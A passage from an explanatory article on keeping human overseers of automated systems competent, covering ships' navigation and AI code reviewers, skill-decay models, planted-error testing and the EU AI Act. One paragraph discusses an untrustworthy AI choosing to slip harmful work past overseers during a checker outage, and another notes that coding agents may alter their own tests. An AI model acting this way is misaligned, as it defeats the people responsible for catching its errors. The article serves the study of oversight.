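This difference matters less than it seems, because satellite positioning is also more accurate than any navigator. A fix from compass bearings may be wrong by a few hundred metres, but it would have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s 17-mile error at once. An overseer who is less capable than the system can therefore still be useful if a rough check can reveal the most harmful errors. For example, an experienced programmer can notice that an agent has deleted the wrong database even if the agent writes better code. But regaining an old skill will not help an overseer catch a subtle flaw in reasoning that they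 cannot follow. They would need new tools or a way to break the problem into parts that a person can judge.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. In a position paper that reports no experiment of its own, they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while following a long stream of the agent's actions and judging each request for approval. The user copes by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Over time, they argue, the user gets less practice in the critical thinking and specialist work that good judgement depends on.

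Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that a satellite receiver does not pose. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If a tired overseer approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim, the developer records the approval as a success. Training then makes such summaries more common, which makes careful checking less likely the next time. Each step is plausible, but they present the full loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

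The evidence that overseers lose skill is weaker than their slogan suggests. Shen and Tamkin showed that people can fail to learn, and the Polish study found a decline that may have been temporary or had other causes. Nobody has followed overseers of AI agents for several years and tested what they can still do without the agents. There is much better evidence that people who use agents often check the agents' work poorly.

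Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some would be familiar to a ship's officer, such as breaks, rotation, and regular work without AI, much as the *Korsvika*'s crew steered some crossings by hand. They also propose that overseers record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and that overseers not benefit from approving its work.

Planting known errors in an agent's output may be the most useful proposal, because it measures what overseers actually catch. Suppose that a company plants two errors a week and a reviewer catches 12 of the 20 planted in ten weeks. The detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of

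√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

which is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The company would have to remove every planted error that the reviewer missed, and staff might resent the surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs realistic errors, because a reviewer who catches obvious ones may still miss those that an agent would make.

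### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it.

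Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without an automated check. The Act has no rule like the American one requiring reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. An organisation could perhaps argue that a single course taken years earlier had made its overseers competent.

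These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators have little evidence for setting a minimum amount of practice, but they could use the delay to require organisations to test their overseers and provide proof of recent unaided performance.

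### Is human checking worth preserving?

Some people doubt that those who oversee AI need to keep practising the work it does. One argument compares AI with compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can execute. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recounts that checking every generated instruction became less practical, so programmers turned to standard test suites, mathematical proofs and comparisons between compilers. Few programmers today could check a compiler's output by hand, and software has not become much worse as a result. On this view, a company should spend money on better automatic checks instead of paying people to practise a job that machines now do.

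The drawbacks of human oversight strengthen the doubters' argument. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main benefit of agents, their ability to work on their own, and that agents may act too fast for a person to follow. The company that He and colleagues studied cut back human review without reversing more of its changes. The Norwegian trial also gives the doubters some support, since it found no lasting loss to prevent.

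The case study itself points out a weakness in the comparison with compilers. A compiler translates precise instructions, whereas a coding agent has to infer what the user wants and may alter its own tests. Someone still has to decide whether the tests describe the right result. Mitchell and colleagues also answer a stronger version of the argument, that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's intentions that nobody needs to watch them. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

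The doubters are probably right that people can't review code line by line as fast as agents produce it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed. The case for giving up human checks altogether is weaker. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged into the main code, and 64.2% of those found afterwards.

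A person who independently finds half of all bugs would cut the share that gets past this AI reviewer from about 20% to

0.204 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

A person who finds only the bugs that the AI also finds would add nothing, so the most valuable human skill is noticing what the AI tends to miss. That skill may be quite different from the one programmers had before AI.

The test also relied on bugs that people had already found. A company that stopped human review would learn of its AI reviewer's mistakes mainly when the software failed.

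## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep in reserve?

A company that relies on an AI reviewer can pay to keep its staff good at finding bugs without it, but it bears that cost every week, and the AI may go a long time without failing. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this decision, centred on verification capacity, which is the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified error without the usual automated check. They chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real organisation.

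### How evidence adds up

A reviewer reads a change to a program and judges how suspicious it looks. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look worse than some faulty ones, so the reviewer has to decide how suspicious a change must look before flagging it. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer lets through. A reviewer who flags more readily misses fewer faulty changes but raises more false alarms.

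Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty changes from sound ones. It is the gap between the average impressions they make, in standard deviations. If the impressions follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% or 0.842 for 20%. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing, and flags faulty and sound changes equally often.

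Gan and Gan assume that the sources of evidence are independent, in which case they add up as follows:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker's precision

The baseline is what people can see without training in the task (0.25 in the illustration), and human skill is what training and practice add. The checker's precision is higher when its readings contain less random error, and zero when the checker is unavailable.

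Suppose that an organisation has a skill of 0.48 and considers adding one unit. With 5% false alarms, the equations give:

| Checker (precision) | Detection with skill 0.48 | Detection with skill 1.48 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 21.5% | 37.1% | about 16 |
| Weak (2.25) | 53.2% | 63.7% | about 10 |
| Strong (16) | 99.3% | 99.5% | about 0.2 |

A strong checker leaves very few errors for people with extra unaided skill to catch. That skill would still be valuable in an outage, but an organisation that expects few outages has little reason to pay for it.

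### A better checker and a weaker fallback

In the illustration, an organisation loses 15% of its skill each period. It can make up the loss by training people or having them do some routine work by hand. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the harm from missed errors. The table shows the result after a long time without an outage, with 5% false alarms.

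| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the model, replacing the weak checker with the strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. The modelled organisation also stops all practice by hand, because a little training is cheaper and supplies all the skill it still wants.

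The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm. Over the long run, including outages, it misses 15.0% of errors with the weak checker and 8.8% with the strong one, so the upgrade is worthwhile on average. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps much less skill. With the medium checker, it detects 23% of errors when an outage begins, compared with 50% for the organisation that bears all the harm.

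A regulator could set a floor, for example by requiring people to be able to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this floor adds nothing to the total cost with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation already meets it. With the strong checker, it raises the total cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, or about 15%. That is still well below the 1.203 for the medium checker, so the organisation could use the best checker and keep a decent fallback, but it has no reason to keep the fallback unless somebody requires it.

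The floor matters more if an AI system is trying to get harmful work past its overseers. With the strong checker, people miss 78.5% of errors at the start of an outage, so an AI that can choose when to attack would do it then. Gan and Gan point out that some methods for controlling untrustworthy AI send a few suspicious outputs to people and rely on an audit to reveal any attack. Detecting 99% of attacks without the checker requires a skill of 15.5, about six times what the organisation with the medium checker has. Postponing the decision until the checker is back is probably more realistic. The floor also covers only the specified kind of error, so an attacker could use a different kind.

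### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

Suppose that an organisation needs a skill of 1 throughout an outage and loses 10% of its skill each period. It starts training people when the outage begins, but the training first counts four periods later. Existing skill therefore has to cover four decisions, one immediately and one in each of the next three periods. Nothing has faded by the first decision, and skill has shrunk three times by the fourth, so the organisation needs a starting stock of

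1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

This shrinks to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1.000. An organisation that starts with exactly 1 has only 0.729 left at the fourth decision.

An organisation needs a smaller reserve if training is already under way. If a course adds 0.2 in time for the third decision, a starting stock of 1.125 is enough. The reserve can also be smaller if working by hand during the outage keeps people's skill from fading.

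The University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a real company that had no reserve of unaided skill. Its accountants had relied for years on software that tracked fixed assets. The company only realised they had lost the skill when a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand, and it had to commission the software provider to fix them. The accountants eventually relearnt the work, but too late to correct the reports before the client read them.

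### Catching more errors by raising more false alarms

An organisation can also detect more errors in an outage by flagging more cases. With the strong checker, people detect 21.5% of errors when it first fails, and 21.5% of the bell curve lies below −0.789. Their sensitivity is therefore

d′ = 1.645 − 0.789 ≈ 0.856

If they accept 20% false alarms instead of 5%, they detect

Φ(0.856 − 0.842) = Φ(0.014) ≈ 50.6%

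without becoming any more skilled. But suppose that they review 1,000 changes, of which ten are faulty. They now catch about five faulty changes instead of two, and flag 198 sound ones instead of about 50. Somebody has to investigate nearly 150 more false alarms to find three more errors. That may be bearable for a week, but as a permanent arrangement it would invite alarm fatigue.

### What to measure

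An organisation can't judge from its output how much unaided skill it has in reserve. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that AI raises output in the short run whether or not it harms the workforce in the long run, and argues for regular assessments without AI. Gan and Gan propose testing people with and without an automated checker, and the checker alone, on a mix of planted errors and sound cases.

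An organisation can use these scores to check whether people use the checker well. With the medium checker, people's unaided d′² is 2.71 and the checker's is 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96, which corresponds to detecting 91% of errors. If people using the checker detect only 85%, their d′² is 7.19, which is 1.77 lower than it should be. Either they notice much the same things as the checker, or they defer to it too readily. Tests in which the checker is deliberately wrong could help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers catch a kind of error when working alone but miss it when the checker approves the change, they are probably deferring.

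The organisation also needs records of how much people practise and how long training takes to improve their scores. The table uses invented examples to show how this might work on a ship and in a software company.

| | Ship that loses satellite positioning | Company that loses its automated code checker |
|---|---|---|
| Error to detect | Ship is over half a mile off its planned track near the coast | Change lets one customer read another's data |
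| Remaining evidence | Radar, visual bearings, depth, dead reckoning | The code itself and ordinary tests |
| Unaided test | Simulator runs with the ship on or off its track | Sound changes mixed with planted errors |
| Test with the checker wrong | Displayed position is a mile out | Checker approves a faulty change |
| Records | Fixes plotted by hand, simulator hours, time to retrain | Unaided reviews, training, time until new reviewers are competent |
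| Safe way to wait | Slow down or stop | Hold the release |

Suppose the ship's officers detect 80% of the off-track cases in the simulator, with a 10% false-alarm rate. Their sensitivity (d′) is 0.842 + 1.282 ≈ 2.12. To detect 90% with the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.56. More practice might close the gap, but until then the company could tell officers to slow down earlier. The Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption* already advises officers who doubt the position to call the master and consider slowing or stopping. Fading skill matters less during a loss of satellite signal, because officers will be plotting fixes on every watch.

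Suppose that the software company's reviewers perform like those with the medium checker and detect 50% of planted errors without it. The company wants 80%. By accepting 20% false alarms, it gets 78.9%, which is close enough for a day's outage. But if the supplier goes out of business and new training takes four months to count, the company needs a reserve. Reaching 80% takes a skill of 2.58, and with a loss of 5% a month the starting stock must be

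2.58 ÷ 0.95³ ≈ 3.0

compared with the 2.46 that the reviewers have. The company would have to train more people in advance or hold back some releases.

Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, has already run a test much like the one for the ship, putting Portuguese navy teams in a simulator with normal, false and jammed satellite signals. The measurements included how long the teams took to detect the problem and how far they strayed from the route. Gan and Gan's model leaves out detection time, which a shipping company would have to add because a crew must notice a problem in time to avoid a reef.

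### A failure that nobody recognises

Gan and Gan assume that people know when the checker has failed. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers did not, so they had no reason to use whatever skill they had kept. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their model covers a silent failure only after somebody recognises it, but their equations can give a rough idea of what happens before then.

Suppose that the checker's readings no longer respond to errors, but people keep giving them the usual weight. The useless readings dilute what people see for themselves, and with 5% false alarms the detection rate becomes

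Φ(unaided d′² ÷ usual d′ with the checker − 1.645)

With the strong checker, unaided d′² is 0.73 and the usual d′ is 4.09, so people detect 7% of errors, hardly better than if they flagged 5% of cases at random. With the weak checker, they still detect 62%, partly because they have kept more skill and pay less attention to the checker.

Extra skill alone does not solve the problem. If people with the strong checker kept as much skill as those with the weak one, they would detect 31% of errors during a silent failure and 75% once they knew the checker had failed. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore has a strong reason to keep testing it. Gan and Gan suggest scoring it regularly on new cases from current work, which could show when the work has moved into areas the checker handles badly.

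Officers test their means of checking the satellite position whenever they compare that position with a radar range or a visual bearing. The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* recommends making these comparisons regularly in coastal waters.

False positions are common enough to justify the effort. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed about ten weeks of positions broadcast by more than 367,000 vessels. They found over 17,000 episodes of physically implausible movement, totalling 31,000 hours. Faulty transponders can also cause such movement, but at least 22 of the 31 places where the episodes clustered showed strong evidence of spoofing. One cluster was at the spot in the Red Sea where the *MSC Antonia* ran aground some months later. The method detects obvious errors, such as positions on land, speeds above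 60 knots and deviations of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted path. It would miss a slow drift like the *Royal Majesty*'s, so it can't show how often officers face the errors that are hardest to notice.

A warning can make officers more alert to false positions. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 certificated seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait and encountered a false satellite position. Those briefed on cyber threats relied less on the main electronic display, made more independent checks and completed more safe passages than those given a routine briefing. However, every run included a false position and each seafarer made only one, so the experiment can't show whether the briefing also causes false alarms or how long its effect lasts.

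### How much depends on the decay rate?

Nobody has measured how quickly ships' officers or overseers of AI agents lose the relevant skills. If training takes four periods to take effect, an organisation that loses 5% of its skill each period needs a starting stock of 1.17 times the requirement, while one that loses 20% needs 1.95 times. The uncertainty about how much to hold grows with the delay. If training takes 12 periods to take effect, a 5% loss requires a starting stock of 1.76 times the requirement and a 10% loss requires 3.19 times. An organisation that doesn't know its decay rate may therefore do better to shorten the delay, perhaps by arranging to borrow practised people from elsewhere.

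A test for one specified error covers only one skill. A reviewer who reliably notices missing permission checks may be poor at finding arithmetic errors, so each skill needs its own test and its own reserve. Planted errors also can't measure how well people detect a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

Finally, a better checker does not always make skill less valuable. Some tools help experts more than novices, for example by drawing attention to evidence that only an expert can interpret. If the checker raises skilled people's d′² by more than other people's, the model's main argument may fail. The reserve calculation would still hold, because it depends only on the requirement, the decay rate and the training lag.

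### Does skill matter while the automation works?

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also treat skill as an investment, but in their basic model it pays off only when the AI fails. While the AI works, involving a less capable person just lowers output. They distinguish the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). A firm invests less in skill if it expects the AI to become more reliable, but doesn't change its investment if it expects the AI only to become more capable.

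Gan and Gan predict that a more accurate checker reduces investment in skill even if outages are no less frequent. Their model disagrees with Singh and colleagues' because it assumes that people also catch errors while the checker works. That seems right for a ship's lookout, and for a code reviewer who finds bugs that the AI misses. Singh and colleagues assume otherwise, which fits jobs in which a person's involvement usually makes the AI's work worse. A company could test the two predictions by making a checker more accurate without changing how often it has outages, then recording whether staff practise less.

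Singh and colleagues add that people learn partly from the AI's failures. The share of work that people must stay involved in to keep their skill steady is

erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × chance of failure + erosion rate)

With an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, people must take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, the skill becomes less useful to the firm, but people must take part in more of the work to maintain it.

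The model also suggests why a company might leave training to its competitors. In one example, one of two identical firms trains its workers and the other does not. Workers can then change employers, and the firm that did no training earns slightly more per worker (7.732 against 7.465). Ships' officers also move between companies, so an industry-wide minimum standard may work better than voluntary practice. In other versions of the model, though, firms train workers more to attract them.

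Buying insurance does not prove that a firm has kept its skill either. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that more insurance for AI failures won't help clients identify competent firms unless insurers inspect how people work with the AI.

Managers may also care less about the future than their staff do. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) compares a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the manager sets AI use at 26% of the maximum, while the worker would choose 14%. The worker's skill eventually settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under the worker's.

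People who still have the skill can also oversee poorly because they make too little effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. In the Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky says that making a skill easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people assume they can catch up later. An organisation can check whether effort is the problem by comparing reviewers' results on announced tests with how often they catch errors planted secretly in everyday work. Reviewers who catch the errors in the tests but miss them in everyday work probably need a lighter workload or a better reason to look, rather than a refresher course.
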